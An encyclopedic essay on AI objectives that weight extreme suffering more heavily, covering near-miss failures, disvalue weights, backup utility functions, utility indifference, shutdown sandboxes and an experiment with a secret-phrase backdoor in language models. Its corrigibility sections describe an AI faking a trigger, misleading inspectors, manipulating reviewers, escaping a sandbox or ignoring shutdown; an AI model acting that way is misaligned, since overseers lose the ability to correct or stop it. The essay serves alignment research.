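# Asymmetric AI objectives that put avoiding extreme disvalue first

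## Near misses and the case for treating good and bad outcomes unequally

An asymmetric objective is a goal for an artificial intelligence (AI) that gives bad outcomes more weight than good outcomes of the same size. Most research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend, aims at a future with as much good in it as possible. A smaller group of writers, many of whom give moral priority to preventing suffering, asks which futures would be worst and how a designer might keep an AI away from them even if the AI fails at every more ambitious goal. Some propose a backup objective, a simpler and more cautious goal that takes over when the main one fails.

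The approach makes sense only if some outcomes are worse than human extinction. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argue that they are, by analogy with a single life. They cite a survey of severely ill hospital patients, most of whom rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and confinement to bed as worse than death. The patients were judging these conditions in advance, so Sotala and Gloor add that some people who do live with bad conditions choose euthanasia where the law allows it. Likewise, a civilisation could survive in conditions that make most of its members suffer enormously for most of their lives. By one estimate they quote, a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If even a small fraction of a population that size lived in misery, their suffering would exceed all the suffering in Earth's history so far.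 "Extreme disvalue" refers to outcomes like these, which are far worse than extinction and usually involve severe suffering on a vast scale.

### Why almost right can be worse than wrong

The stock example of a badly aligned AI is a machine that maximises the number of paperclips in the universe. It kills everyone because people use resources that could become paperclips. Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an entry by Eliezer Yudkowsky in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives a reason to expect death and nothing worse from most such machines. To bring about one of the very worst futures deliberately, an AI would have to aim for a narrow range of extremely bad states of the world, and most simple goals do not pick out any such states.

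The paperclip machine has no reason to create suffering creatures for their own sake, but an AI whose goal refers to minds might. Brian Tomasik, on his site Reducing Suffering, uses the term "near miss" for an AI whose makers get alignment almost but not quite right, possibly with disastrous results. (In aviation and industrial safety, a near miss is an incident in which nobody got hurt.) *Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor, 2016), a paper for a research group now called the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes a case called "miserable creatures". The programmers write a goal with terms for sentient or human-like beings and for the conditions that are supposed to be good for them. Because of a programming mistake, a loophole or a side effect, the conditions they actually specify are bad for those beings. The AI maximises this goal, so it fills as many regions of the universe as it can with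 creatures living under those conditions.

In a similar example from Tomasik, people ask an AI for as many happy minds as possible, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong. It produces abnormal brains prone to depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. This outcome would be terrifying, but because the suffering is incidental, he thinks it would be much less dense than after a sign error, which makes an AI pursue the exact opposite of its goal.

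The flaw could come from the values an AI learns rather than from an ordinary bug. Some approaches to alignment would have the AI learn human values from the evidence people leave behind, which includes some strange values. Sotala and Gloor recall that some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they feared it would give women improper dreams, which they thought worse than the pain. A learning process that gave too much weight to such values could produce a goal that resembles human morality in most respects but tolerates, or even celebrates, a great deal of agony.

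In all these cases, alignment work itself brings suffering into the AI's calculation. Most possible goals are indifferent to suffering, as DiGiovanni points out in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* ("s-risks" are risks of suffering on a cosmic scale). Training that almost succeeds makes suffering highly relevant to the AI's decisions, and an error at that point can push those decisions the wrong way. Tomasik describes the resulting risk of a near miss as a curve. The risk is close to zero with no alignment research, because nobody has tried to give the AI human values, then rises to a peak and falls to zero with perfect alignment. Whether a little more research raises or lowers the risk depends on which side of the peak the field is on now, which Tomasik does not claim to know.

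He also does not claim that near misses are worse than other failures in total. A near-miss AI might have absorbed enough of human morality to rule out the most extreme agonies, which a paperclip-maximizing AI would simulate if doing so were useful. It might also misunderstand sentience so badly that it creates few sentient beings. The defensible claim is only that some near misses would be far worse than indifference, and that they could matter a great deal even at low probability.

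### Three kinds of failure

Gloor places near misses between two other kinds of failure, and he sorts all three by how much control the makers had.

In "controlled AI gone bad", the AI has exactly the goals its makers wanted, but those goals are bad. The AI might disregard animals and unfamiliar digital minds. It might serve people who want to punish members of an outgroup. It might give every living human a planet or a galaxy with no rules about what happens there, and some of those owners will be sadists. Gloor also includes an AI that maximises happiness and disregards other value systems. Such an AI would prefer less suffering, other things equal, but it would use workers that suffer if that let it build its happy worlds faster.

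Near misses are failures by AI makers who knew the risks and tried to get things right. Besides outcomes with miserable creatures, Gloor lists "black swans", where the AI cares about minds in the right way but reasons from bad priors, a mistaken picture of what exists, or a faulty decision theory.

"Uncontrolled AI" has goals that nobody intended and that will usually have nothing to do with sentient beings. It can still cause suffering as a by-product, in the subroutines that do its work, in detailed simulations of evolution, or in wars with other powerful AIs. Gloor adds that a modest goal is not necessarily a safe one. A paperclip maximiser would use all the matter it could get for paperclips and have little left for simulations, while an AI whose only goal is to protect one existing paperclip would have almost the whole universe available to run them.

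Leighton and Veldran (2026), in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, distinguish human misuse of AI, uncontrolled AI with misaligned goals, and uncontrolled AI that faithfully carries out flawed human values. They put most emphasis on the last, which is close to Gloor's worry about makers who get what they want, except that here nobody can correct the result. They don't give near misses a separate category. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the international duty to regulate AI, doesn't either. It classifies AI by whether it is aligned and whether it is under control. The worst case is then a misaligned superintelligence out of control, and alignment serves as a failsafe in case control is lost. This ranking is reasonable as far as it goes, but it treats alignment as either present or absent, so it can't capture the near-miss argument that harm may not fall steadily as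 alignment improves.

### Whether the worst is easier to avoid than the best is to reach

Gloor's positive argument is that steering around a particular set of terrible futures should be easier than hitting one highly specific good one. For an AI to produce a utopia, he argues, the right group has to build it, know how to program good values into it, and have either a satisfactory account of those values or a sound procedure for working them out. Finally, the group may have to get decision theory right and guard against many failures that are hard to foresee. If each of these four conditions had an independent 80 percent chance of being met (an illustrative figure), all four would be met about 41 percent of the time. Avoiding the terrible outcomes does not require all four. A year later, Sotala and Gloor made the stronger claim that it is "much easier" to give an AI goals that merely keep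 it from creating a future of negative value.

This argument from the size of the targets is plausible but incomplete, because avoidance also has many conditions. Gloor's own typology contains nine routes to a very bad outcome, and a designer would have to close all of them. The designer must also describe what the AI should avoid. An AI that builds miserable creatures because of a flawed notion of happiness may well score their lives as good, and an instruction to avoid bad lives will not restrain it if the instruction relies on the same notion. Avoidance is the easier task only if a rough description of suffering is enough and does not inherit the errors of the full theory of human values.

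DiGiovanni thinks that reducing these risks might require solving only parts of the control problem, through coarse steering of an AI's preferences. But he says it is unclear whether such risks are more solvable than others. He also grants that the worst of them seem much less likely than extinction, which limits the value of the work for anyone who expects the long-run future to be very good. A designer therefore has to decide numerically how much weight to give a small chance of something terrible.

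### Four plans

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, higher for better. The expected utility of a plan, or its expected value in what follows, is the average of those numbers weighted by probability:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

where the plan leads to outcome i with probability pᵢ and outcome i has utility uᵢ. An agent that maximises expected utility picks the plan with the largest sum. The baseline is the outcome that receives the number zero. Value lies above it and disvalue below.

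Suppose an AI must choose among four plans. Plan A is ambitious. It will very probably bring about a flourishing future, but it has a small chance of achieving nothing and a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending in a near miss. Plan C is cautious and makes modest improvements at a tiny risk. Under Plan N the AI does nothing, so someone else might cause a disaster. Plan S ends civilisation painlessly, so no one is left to suffer. The numbers are invented, and any outcome below −50,000 counts as extreme disvalue.

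| Plan | Outcomes, with probabilities | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| A (ambitious) | +1,000 (0.989); 0 (0.01); −100,000 (0.001) | 889 |
| C (cautious) | +10 (0.999999); −100,000 (0.000001) | about 9.9 |
| N (do nothing) | 0 (0.99999); −100,000 (0.00001) | −1 |
| S (end civilisation) | −1,000 (1) | −1,000 |

A has the highest plain expected value by a wide margin. The disaster takes 100 points off A's score of 989, and is too improbable to take off more. If probability shifted from the good outcome to the disaster, A would stay ahead of C until the chance of disaster reached roughly 0.97 percent, nearly ten times the figure in the table. Someone who accepts these numbers but still finds A reckless at one in a thousand must want a rule other than plain expected value.

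### What "more weight" means

The obvious remedy, counting disvalue more heavily, has no definite meaning until utility has a fixed zero point. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number a and adding the same constant b changes every plan's expected value from EU to a × EU + b, because the probabilities within each plan sum to one. The order of the plans stays the same. For instance, adding 100,000 to each outcome in the table changes the four expected values to 100,889, about 100,009.9, 99,999 and 99,000. Plan A still ranks first, but the catastrophe now has utility zero and no outcome is negative.

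If the designer multiplies all disvalue by ten, the AI's choice of plan depends on where the scale puts zero, even though that made no difference under plain expected value. On the original scale, Plan A falls to 989 − 1,000 = −11 and Plan C comes out at about 9, so the AI chooses C. On the shifted scale there is no disvalue to multiply, so the AI chooses A. It also chooses A if the designer subtracts 1,000 from every original number, so that the flourishing future scores zero and everything else scores less. All four expected values are then negative, and multiplying each by ten doesn't change their order.

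So the choice of baseline needs an argument, and authors choose different baselines. Sotala and Gloor use a simplified calculus in which a mostly happy life counts +1, never existing counts 0 and a mostly unhappy life counts −1. A population with more unhappy lives than happy ones is then worse than an empty world. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth, also sets welfare at zero when a misaligned AI causes immediate extinction. In the four plans, zero is instead the world as it would go if the AI did nothing and no disaster followed. Painless extinction then scores −1,000, and giving disvalue more weight makes that score worse.

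Comparing value with disvalue requires a common unit as well as a zero point. In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, the philosopher Ord raises this problem for the claim that suffering matters more than happiness. He argues that neither has an obvious natural unit, so it is hard to see what the comparison means. The only coherent reading he finds measures both by what they contribute to a person's wellbeing.

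Knutsson (2016) accepts that the requirement is demanding. Happiness and suffering would have to lie on a single scale with a zero point, on which one experience can meaningfully be called twice the size of another, and people would have to be able to measure them without letting their own values affect the result. He replies that "equal weight" requires the same things. Suppose one observer puts a given agony at −100,000 and a second puts it at −1,000,000, while they agree about everything good. The first observer would then describe the second's equal weighting as giving the agony ten times as much weight.

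Knutsson seems right that the difficulty affects both sides. It is less of an obstacle for an AI designer than it sounds, because a machine with stipulated numbers and a stipulated zero will behave in a definite way whether or not there is a natural unit. People would still disagree morally about which numbers to choose, and they can't interpret a weight of ten without seeing the scale it applies to.

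Writers have proposed four main forms for an asymmetric objective once its scale and baseline are set. A disvalue weight multiplies everything below the baseline by a finite number k before adding it to the value above. Lexical priority compares plans on extreme disvalue first and uses other goods only to break ties. A worst-case criterion judges a plan by its worst possible outcome, or by the average over a chosen fraction of its worst cases. A bounded utility function caps the value of any outcome, so beyond a certain point a bigger prize cannot justify a bigger risk.

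## How a backup objective is attached to the main one

A designer can make any of these four forms always active, so that it shapes every decision the AI makes, or use it as a backup objective that applies only after the main objective has failed. With a backup objective, the AI may pursue good outcomes as boldly as the designer likes until that failure.

The four plans illustrate how much this difference matters. An AI that always multiplies disvalue by ten chooses the cautious Plan C over Plan A and gives up about 879 points of plain expected value, although Plan A would have ended in disaster only once in a thousand cases. Now suppose the AI normally follows Plan A but switches to Plan C when a test run before it acts detects a flaw that would lead to the near miss. If the test catches nine in ten of these flaws, the chance of disaster drops to about one in ten thousand, and the expected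 value rises from 889 to about 979. False alarms reduce this gain, because each one sends the AI to Plan C when Plan A would have done no harm. If the test gives a false alarm in more than about 9 percent of sound cases, the designer would do better, on plain expected value, with no backup at all. A test that gives its result only after the AI has acted prevents nothing. A backup therefore gives up little expected value only if it has a good trigger, the condition that decides which objective applies.

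### One utility function with a condition in it

In his 2016 paper, Gloor proposed "multi-layered goal functions", in which a backup goal takes over if the top layer does not meet certain safety criteria. He expected this to work best against near misses, because people who try hard to get alignment right will also be open to adding a backup. For projects that pay little attention to safety, he suggested giving systems a "dummy goal" during research. This goal should be easy to program, interesting enough for researchers to measure progress with, and tolerable if the system unexpectedly became far more intelligent than the researchers.

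Caspar Oesterheld worked on the same idea for an AI that maximises a utility function. In the summary that Baumann gives in *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*, such an AI falls back on a secondary utility function if the primary one "fails". The secondary function is more cautious than ambitious, and it might be risk-averse so that the AI prefers compromise to conflict. Both go into a single function as conditionals:

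U = U₁ if T holds
U = U₂ if T does not hold

U₁ is the main objective, U₂ is the backup, and T is the trigger, written as a condition that holds while the main objective is working as intended.

Both objectives go into a single function because an AI with U₁ alone would resist any attempt to replace it. Suppose the AI expects a U₁ score of 0.8 if it carries on and only 0.1 if an AI with U₂ takes over. Preventing the replacement is then worth 0.7 to it, because it judges outcomes only by U₁. An AI with the conditional function already judges outcomes by U₂ whenever T fails, so the switch does not change its goal. If it protects its goal from tampering, it also protects the backup. Baumann claims only that this "might avoid" the incentive to resist.

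Some of the incentive survives, because the AI still prefers whichever branch has the higher expected utility. Suppose it expects 0.8 from U₁ and 0.3 from U₂ on a common scale. When T is about to fail, the AI gains 0.5 by making T appear to hold, perhaps by corrupting a test or misleading an inspector. Even if T has only a 10 percent chance of failing, securing it is worth 0.05, which justifies any tampering that lowers the AI's expected utility by less than that. If the AI expected more from U₂ than from U₁, it would gain by making T fail. This could easily happen with a modest backup goal, since a capable AI might satisfy it almost completely and expect 0.95 from it.

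### Compensating the AI for the switch

The most developed repair comes from work on off switches, where the backup objective is to shut down. Arbital's *Utility indifference* sets three conditions for a switch between two utility functions. The AI should want to keep the switch working even when it can modify itself, and it should not want to stop anyone from pressing the switch or to get anyone to press it. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) look for utility functions that produce this behaviour. They call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. They also want the AI to pass the shutdown behaviour on to any new systems it builds.

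A designer could try to make the two branches equally attractive by rescaling them in advance. LessWrong's *Utility indifference* explains why that fails: nobody can foresee the best policy the AI will find under each function. If the designer adds 0.5 to U₂ today and the AI later discovers a way to get 0.9 from U₁, an incentive of 0.1 to avoid the switch comes back. Stuart Armstrong's proposal, the first for this problem, has the AI work out the correction itself:

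U = U₁ if T holds
U = U₂ + θ if T does not hold
θ = max E[U₁] − max E[U₂]

E stands for expected value, and each maximum is over the actions available to the AI. In the example, θ is 0.5, so the expected value is 0.8 on either branch.

The details of the calculation matter. Suppose the AI works out θ separately for each policy, from what it expects if T holds and what it expects if T fails, and let q be the probability that T fails. The policy is then worth

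(1 − q) E[U₁ | T] + q (E[U₂ | not T] + E[U₁ | T] − E[U₂ | not T]) = E[U₁ | T]

The probability q drops out, as intended, but so does U₂, so the AI plans as though the switch will never come. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists this kind of "ignorance" as a separate method and reports Armstrong's result that it is equivalent to indifference in a certain sense. An AI that ignores the switch will not try to leave the world in a state where the backup could achieve much, and it may use up resources or start irreversible projects that the backup would need to stop.

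The formula can also give the AI a reason to cause the switch. Suppose a plan scores 1.0 with good luck and 0.6 with bad luck, at even odds. If the AI makes T fail whenever its luck is bad, its average over the cases where T holds rises from 0.8 to 1.0. The designer can remove this incentive by setting the compensation, at the moment of the switch, to the score the AI would then have expected if T had continued to hold. The AI then gets 0.6 in an unlucky case, so it gains nothing by causing the switch.

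*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines compensation of roughly this kind and finds it brittle. The AI lets people shut it down if avoiding the off switch gives it slightly less utility than leaving the switch alone, but nothing guarantees that small differences in utility will fall that way. An exactly indifferent AI has no preferred action in many situations, and it has no reason to build the off switch into its successors. A backup objective would have the same problem. If maintaining a sensor lowers the AI's utility by 0.001 and T depends on that sensor, an indifferent AI will let it break.

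Soares and colleagues concluded that nobody had shown that any of the proposals met all their requirements. *The Shutdown Problem* draws on later theorems that make the difficulty precise, and it explores incomplete preferences as a way round it. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs will prefer whichever one adds a pound to the salary, but someone with a "preferential gap" between them will still have no preference. A gap between the branches could stop small savings from leading an AI to disable the trigger, but it would not give the AI a reason to repair a broken one.

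Another approach makes the AI uncertain about its own objective, so that it treats a person's decision to switch it off as evidence that being off is better. According to the 2018 review, the AI may then ignore the command when it thinks the person is likely to choose badly. That would be dangerous in a near miss, where the AI's confidence in its own judgement may be part of the fault.

### What should count as failure

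Making the trigger T depend on a fact the AI can't influence removes the incentive to tamper instead of offsetting it. T might be the result of an inspection that ended before anyone turned the AI on, or whether the goal originally installed matched the version the inspectors approved. But such an inspection can't detect flaws that appear only when the AI has new powers or faces new situations. Many near misses will involve such flaws, because careful makers will have fixed the flaws they could see. To catch later failures, T has to depend on events in which the AI takes part.

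The designer also has to decide whether T refers to a fact or to a record of it. If T is a reading on a monitor, a faked reading is as good as a real one. If T is the fact that the monitor is supposed to measure, an AI that fakes the reading gains nothing under its own objective, but the designer has to describe that fact in terms the AI can apply to the world. Describing "the AI is doing what we intended" in such terms is the alignment problem again.

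Human reviewers can recognise failures that no formula covers, but an AI can influence them. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes how an AI that accepts corrections from people acquires an incentive to manipulate them into changes that remove barriers to a higher score. Reviewers who decide whether T holds would face the same risk of manipulation.

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, proposes making shutdown the AI's primary goal and useful work its secondary one. An AI too weak to shut itself down would do the work, because that is the best it can achieve, while one more powerful than its makers expected would shut itself down. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, or restricted computing environments. The outer one is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any ability that would worry the designers also lets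 the AI escape it and reach a shutdown button just outside. For example, the designers could set up a public website that opens the inner sandbox when anyone visits it, and tell the AI about it. An AI that gained free access to the web could then shut itself down at once.

Conitzer's proposal differs from an ordinary tripwire, which shuts an AI down when it shows signs of dangerous activity, because Conitzer's AI would be looking for the tripwire. Baumann suggests tripwires aimed at the worst outcomes, such as a staged opportunity to gain a great deal while causing vast suffering. He concedes that a superintelligent AI might recognise and avoid any trap humans design.

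An AI that is eager to shut itself down creates other dangers. It might do so by blowing up the world, or first launch other powerful systems to make sure it stays off. If its goal is only to press the shutdown button, it may find a way to press it without shutting down. Conitzer suggests making the goal to press the button and thereby shut down, quickly and with little effect on the world, though he grants that these conditions are hard to specify. The method also responds to an AI's capability rather than to faults in its values, so a near miss, an AI with slightly wrong values, keeps running if it can't get out of the inner sandbox. Conitzer therefore presents shutdown as an addition to other alignment methods. He doesn't think anyone can prove in general that adding it does no harm, because it could shut down an unexpectedly powerful AI that might have turned out well.

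People must also agree on what counts as failure. Gloor thought the two main difficulties for a backup were making it take over in the right circumstances and choosing safety criteria acceptable to people with different values. In Gloor's example, an AI uses suffering workers to build happy worlds faster. A person who puts preventing suffering first would want T to fail here, but a classical utilitarian, who weighs total happiness against total suffering, might not. Gloor is probably right that most moral views oppose vast suffering, but they disagree about whose suffering counts. Anyone who doubts that digital minds can suffer will regard a switch made for their sake as a false alarm, and, as the earlier arithmetic shows, false alarms quickly use up the benefit.

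Whoever sets the trigger may also be tempted to loosen it. Conitzer imagines operators whose AI has just shut itself down. They could study what happened, or they could strengthen the inner sandbox and restart the AI, repeating this until it does its job at a level of capability that should have worried them. Competition would push them towards the quick restart. He also worries about a society that comes to depend on an AI which then finds a way to shut itself down. *Idea: Safe Fallback Regulations for Widely Deployed AI* proposes that providers keep weaker, safer models ready for such an emergency. This would reduce the disruption, but people would have to switch to those models themselves, whereas a backup objective is supposed to work even when people can no longer intervene.

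### Flaws that the main objective and the backup share

If the main objective fails with probability 0.1, and the backup then fails with probability 0.1, the probability that both fail is 0.01. The backup's figure is plausible only if whatever caused the main objective to fail does not affect the backup. If both rely on the same wrong definition of suffering, the backup might fail with probability 0.6 once the main objective has failed, and the probability that both fail would be 0.06.

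The lower figure holds only if the trigger catches every failure. If it misses one in ten, the risk nearly doubles, to 0.1 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.019. The trigger can also share the main objective's flaw. If it checks for bad lives using the same mistaken notion of happiness, the backup never takes over, however good it is.

A designer won't know in advance which figure applies. Nick Bostrom makes the general point in *Existential Risk* that most of a risk may come from the chance that the analysis showing it to be small is wrong. A designer who gives the 0.01 figure a 90 percent probability and the 0.06 figure the other 10 percent faces an overall risk of 0.015. Two fifths of that risk comes from the less likely figure.

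Baumann compares safety measures for AI with two engineering practices. Redundancy duplicates an important component, as with a backup generator, while a fail-safe design limits the damage from a particular failure, as with a fire suppression system. He doubts that combining unreliable measures is a good way to align an AI with human values, but he thinks it may work better against the worst outcomes. However, extra measures help much less if they all depend on the same assumption. A backup made by copying the main objective and adding caution would repeat that objective's mistakes about which beings can suffer and what makes their lives bad.

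A separate definition of suffering would help, but it is unclear whether anyone can supply one. Baumann thinks a rule against creating suffering would meet many conceptual and practical problems, and he asks for something more technical than "a conscious experience of subjectively negative valence". He cites a paper in which Oesterheld tries to formalise preference utilitarianism, the view that what matters is the satisfaction of preferences, in models of the physical world. He also mentions a system that Cambridge researchers built to assess pain in sheep. The system is some evidence that machines can learn to recognise suffering in a familiar animal, but it is weak evidence about digital minds, which may have no body or behaviour that people know how to read.

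A backup objective can use a cruder definition than the main objective needs. Baumann suggests watching for correlates of suffering, such as the creation of new sentient beings, and requiring human approval for potentially harmful actions. A complete ban on creating new minds would severely limit an AI meant to build a flourishing civilisation. As a backup, the ban prevents only the good that the AI could still have done after its main objective had failed, so the designer can make the forbidden category much broader than necessary.

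Still, a ban on new minds requires some account of which computations are minds. Making the backup modest isn't enough either, since Gloor's AI that protects a single paperclip has almost the whole universe left over for simulations. To avoid these problems, a backup has to limit what the AI does with its resources, whatever they contain. Shutdown is the simplest version, and it needs no concept of suffering. It leaves the world roughly where Plan N does. Leaving suffering out also helps because, according to LessWrong's *Hyperexistential separation*, describing a terrible outcome to a system can bring its design closer to one that produces it. For a backup meant to work despite mistakes about suffering, shutdown or something close to it seems the better choice, even though it can't stop anyone else from causing harm.

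### Fallback behaviour in trained models

Conditional utility functions assume that engineers can write down an AI's goals. Developers of language models rely on training and written instructions, neither of which installs a formula. Conitzer considers a model trained always to complete every objective it receives. An operator tells it to shut down quickly, and to do a task only if it can't shut down. The model might delay shutting down until it has finished the task, perhaps making major changes in the world first. Training could also produce a model that appears to have the right layered goal in every evaluation but pursues a different goal elsewhere.

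Stastny (2025), in *Plan B*, a talk on training language models to fail less severely, reports experiments with a looser kind of backup. He and his colleagues first gave models a deliberate fault. The models refused harmful requests, such as how to make a bomb, but answered them usefully if the prompt contained a secret phrase. The researchers then trained the models, without the phrase, on answers ranked from best to worst: refusal, a useless or misleading answer, and a useful answer to a harmful request. When prompts included the phrase again, the models gave markedly fewer of the most harmful answers, whereas ordinary refusal training had barely changed their behavior. The effect appeared in models from three developers, and their performance on harmless tasks did not fall much.

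This kind of backup has no trigger for the model to manipulate, because the model learns a ranking of failures and does not have to detect that it has failed. Stastny gives more speculative reasons for thinking developers might influence a misaligned model's goals without fully aligning it. A model that behaves well in training only to serve some hidden goal would do so whatever that goal was, so training might alter parts of the goal without affecting the good behaviour. The model might also conceal only some of its preferences because it judged misrepresenting all of them too risky.

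As a side effect, the method made the models refuse harmful requests less often overall, because the training sometimes rewarded a useless answer. The extra answers were rarely useful. Stastny wanted laboratories to test the method thoroughly before adopting it.

It is also unclear how much the models learned about better and worse failures. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, suggested a comparison in which the middle option was a refusal in German. Stastny expected this to be quite effective too, because training a model on text it would hardly ever produce changes its behaviour broadly. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from disrupting the planted fault. In an earlier experiment, the researchers trained a model to print "MEOW" in capitals on cue. When they then trained it to answer ordinary requests in lower case, the cue either stopped working or sometimes produced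 "meow". In all these experiments, the researchers planted the fault themselves and knew which substitute behaviour would be less harmful. The makers of a near miss would have to rank its possible failures before seeing any of them.

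## Counting disvalue more heavily than value

To apply a disvalue weight, the AI first adds up each plan's outcomes above zero, weighted by probability, to get the expected upside G. It does the same for the outcomes below zero, dropping the minus sign, to get the expected disvalue D. It then ranks plans by

score = G − kD

where k is the disvalue weight. Setting k to 1 gives plain expected value.

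| Plan | G | D | Score at k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (ambitious) | 989 | 100 | 889 | 489 | −11 | −9,011 |
| C (cautious) | 10 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9 | 0 |
| N (do nothing) | 0 | 1 | −1 | −5 | −10 | −100 |
| S (end civilisation) | 0 | 1,000 | −1,000 | −5,000 | −10,000 | −100,000 |

Plan C overtakes Plan A when k reaches about 9.8, where 989 − 100k equals 10 − 0.1k. Weighting disvalue by k divides the risk of disaster that the AI will tolerate by roughly k. Under plain expected value, A stayed ahead of C until the chance of disaster reached about 0.97 percent. With k at 10 the limit is about 0.098 percent, and with k at 100 it is about 0.0099 percent.

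With painless extinction set at −1,000, no weight makes Plan S attractive, because S has more expected disvalue than any other plan. If the designer sets extinction at zero instead, every outcome's value rises by 1,000. The AI still switches from A to C at nearly the same weight, a k of about 9.9. But S scores zero whatever the weight, while C's score turns negative once k passes about 10,200. Above that weight, the AI chooses S, ending civilisation to remove a one-in-a-million chance of disaster. A designer who sets extinction at zero therefore can't assume that a higher weight is always safer.

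### Upsides large enough to swamp the weight

Suppose Plan A's good outcome is worth one billion instead of 1,000. Its score becomes 989,000,000 − 100k, and C overtakes it only when k reaches about 9.9 million. The weight at which the AI switches is the difference between the two plans' upsides divided by the difference between their expected disvalues:

k = (G of A − G of C) / (D of A − D of C)

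If the disvalues stay the same, a million times more upside requires a weight about a million times larger.

*Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* suggests adding a "never cause suffering" component to the AI's reward function, strong enough that no other goal can outweigh it. Baumann notes in a footnote that if the other goals have unbounded utility, this component would have to be infinitely strong to work reliably. Whatever finite weight k the designer gives disvalue, some possible plan has an upside larger than k times its expected disvalue, and a capable AI will look for it. Baumann thinks the approach is more promising when the other goals are bounded. If no outcome can count for more than +1,000, a weight of 10,000 gives a negative score to every plan with an expected disvalue above 0.1. He also mentions a "moral parliament", in which a faction opposed to suffering holds a large share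 of the votes, perhaps a majority, and giving the other factions more to gain would not by itself reduce that share.

An unbounded goal can outweigh the extra weight on disvalue only if the upside can grow faster than the disvalue. If a more ambitious Plan A had a million times the upside but also risked a disaster a million times larger, the AI would still switch at a k of about 9.9. The upside and disvalue might grow together for an AI whose good outcomes are happy minds and whose disasters are miserable ones, since both grow with the resources it controls. They would not for a goal such as paperclips, where the AI may be able to increase its output indefinitely without causing more suffering.

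Choosing an enormous k in advance would protect against large upsides outweighing a disaster, but the same k applies to small harms. With k at 9.9 million, the AI would reject a certain gain of 1,000 if it came with a single unit of disvalue, which is one hundred-thousandth of Plan A's disaster. Vinding argues in *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering* that the priority of suffering over pleasure should grow as the suffering becomes more intense. A designer could follow him by keeping k at 1 for ordinary harms and raising it only for disvalue beyond −50,000. The choice between A and C would still depend on the weight, but minor harms would no longer block large benefits.

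### Moral grounds for the weight

For people who hold suffering-focused ethical views, which give priority to reducing suffering, k can express what they actually value. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) defines a person's "normative exchange rate" as how much happiness it takes to counterbalance a given amount of suffering. Efforts to prevent extinction are then worthwhile only if the expected ratio of future happiness to suffering exceeds that rate. In the example, Plan A's ratio of upside to disvalue is 9.89, so A scores above zero only for people whose exchange rate is lower.

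Many people who think suffering matters more would still choose Plan A. Ord uses the name "weak negative utilitarianism" for the view that happiness and suffering both count but suffering counts more. Knutsson points out that a weak negative utilitarian need not give suffering vastly more weight. At an exchange rate of two, A scores 789 and easily beats C. Knutsson also responds to Ord's claim that no mainstream philosopher has supported negative utilitarianism. He lists several who accept it or something close to it, including Arrhenius and Bykvist, who hold that suffering has greater weight than happiness, and he quotes James Griffin's doctrine that promoting happiness is "a slighter obligation than eliminating suffering". These views support a k above 1, but they don't by themselves support a k of ten.

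Ord thinks other views explain the intuitions better. When people would rather relieve someone's misery than add to the pleasures of someone already happy, they may simply want to help whoever is worse off. He tests this with a choice between sparing a very fortunate person some minor suffering and giving some happiness to a person whose life is wretched. Anyone who would choose the happiness, or who hesitates, is at least partly moved by concern for the worst off. Which explanation is right matters less for near misses than for ordinary policy, because the creatures in a near miss are both suffering and worse off than anyone else, so either view would give a designer a reason to count their misery heavily.

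Ord's main objection is that giving suffering extra weight can make everyone worse off. Suppose everyone in some situation wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness, with both measured by their contribution to wellbeing. The trade improves each person's life, but any weight above two makes it wrong, and the view would require others to prevent it. For smaller weights, different numbers give the same result.

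Ord illustrates such trades with people who go to the gym or sprint for a bus to reach the theatre on time. Knutsson replies that a healthy person doing these things may never fall below zero, so no suffering is involved. If these activities do involve suffering, they often prevent more suffering later, such as health problems from lack of exercise. These replies address the everyday examples but not the stipulated trade of 5 for 10. An AI that used a weight of ten to manage people's lives would block some trades that they had good reason to want.

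A narrower weight avoids this. The website Socrethics contrasts Ord's version, which applies the weight both within a life and between people, with a "moderate" version that applies it only between people. A person could then accept suffering in exchange for their own happiness at equal weight, but one person's suffering would count extra against another's happiness. The miserable creatures in a near miss are not the people who would have enjoyed the flourishing future, so the narrower weight still applies to the outcome the designer fears. The AI would have to track who bears each harm and who receives each benefit, which the formula G − kD does not do.

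Some moral arguments lead past any finite weight. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives such a conclusion from two premises:

- Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
- Whatever good lives someone adds to the world, adding enough lives that are not worth living, however mildly bad they are, makes the outcome worse overall.

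He also assumes that any two populations can be ranked, that the ranking is transitive (if X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z), and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to it. It follows that even one tortured life is worse than any number of mildly bad ones. If 1,000 mildly bad lives were at least as bad as one tortured life, then for any number of tortured lives, 1,000 times as many mildly bad lives would be at least as bad, which contradicts the first premise. By the second premise, however many good lives there are, enough mildly bad lives outweigh them. A single tortured life is worse than all of those mildly bad lives, so it outweighs the good lives too.

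This argument does not justify a large k. Under the rule G − kD, the disvalue of ten billion tortured lives is finite, so enough mildly bad lives will add up to more. Raising k multiplies both totals by the same factor, so it cannot change which is larger. A designer who uses a finite weight must therefore reject Mogensen's first premise, and anyone who accepts both premises needs lexical priority, which allows no trade-offs.

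Mogensen does not recommend his conclusion. He thinks its most serious problem is that it appears to favour the extinction of all sentient life, since some future life will almost certainly be bad enough to cross the threshold. He suggests that this problem may be a reason to accept that enough mildly bad lives could be worse than ten billion lives of agony. A finite weight on disvalue implies the same thing, so his paper gives some support to people who defend such a weight.

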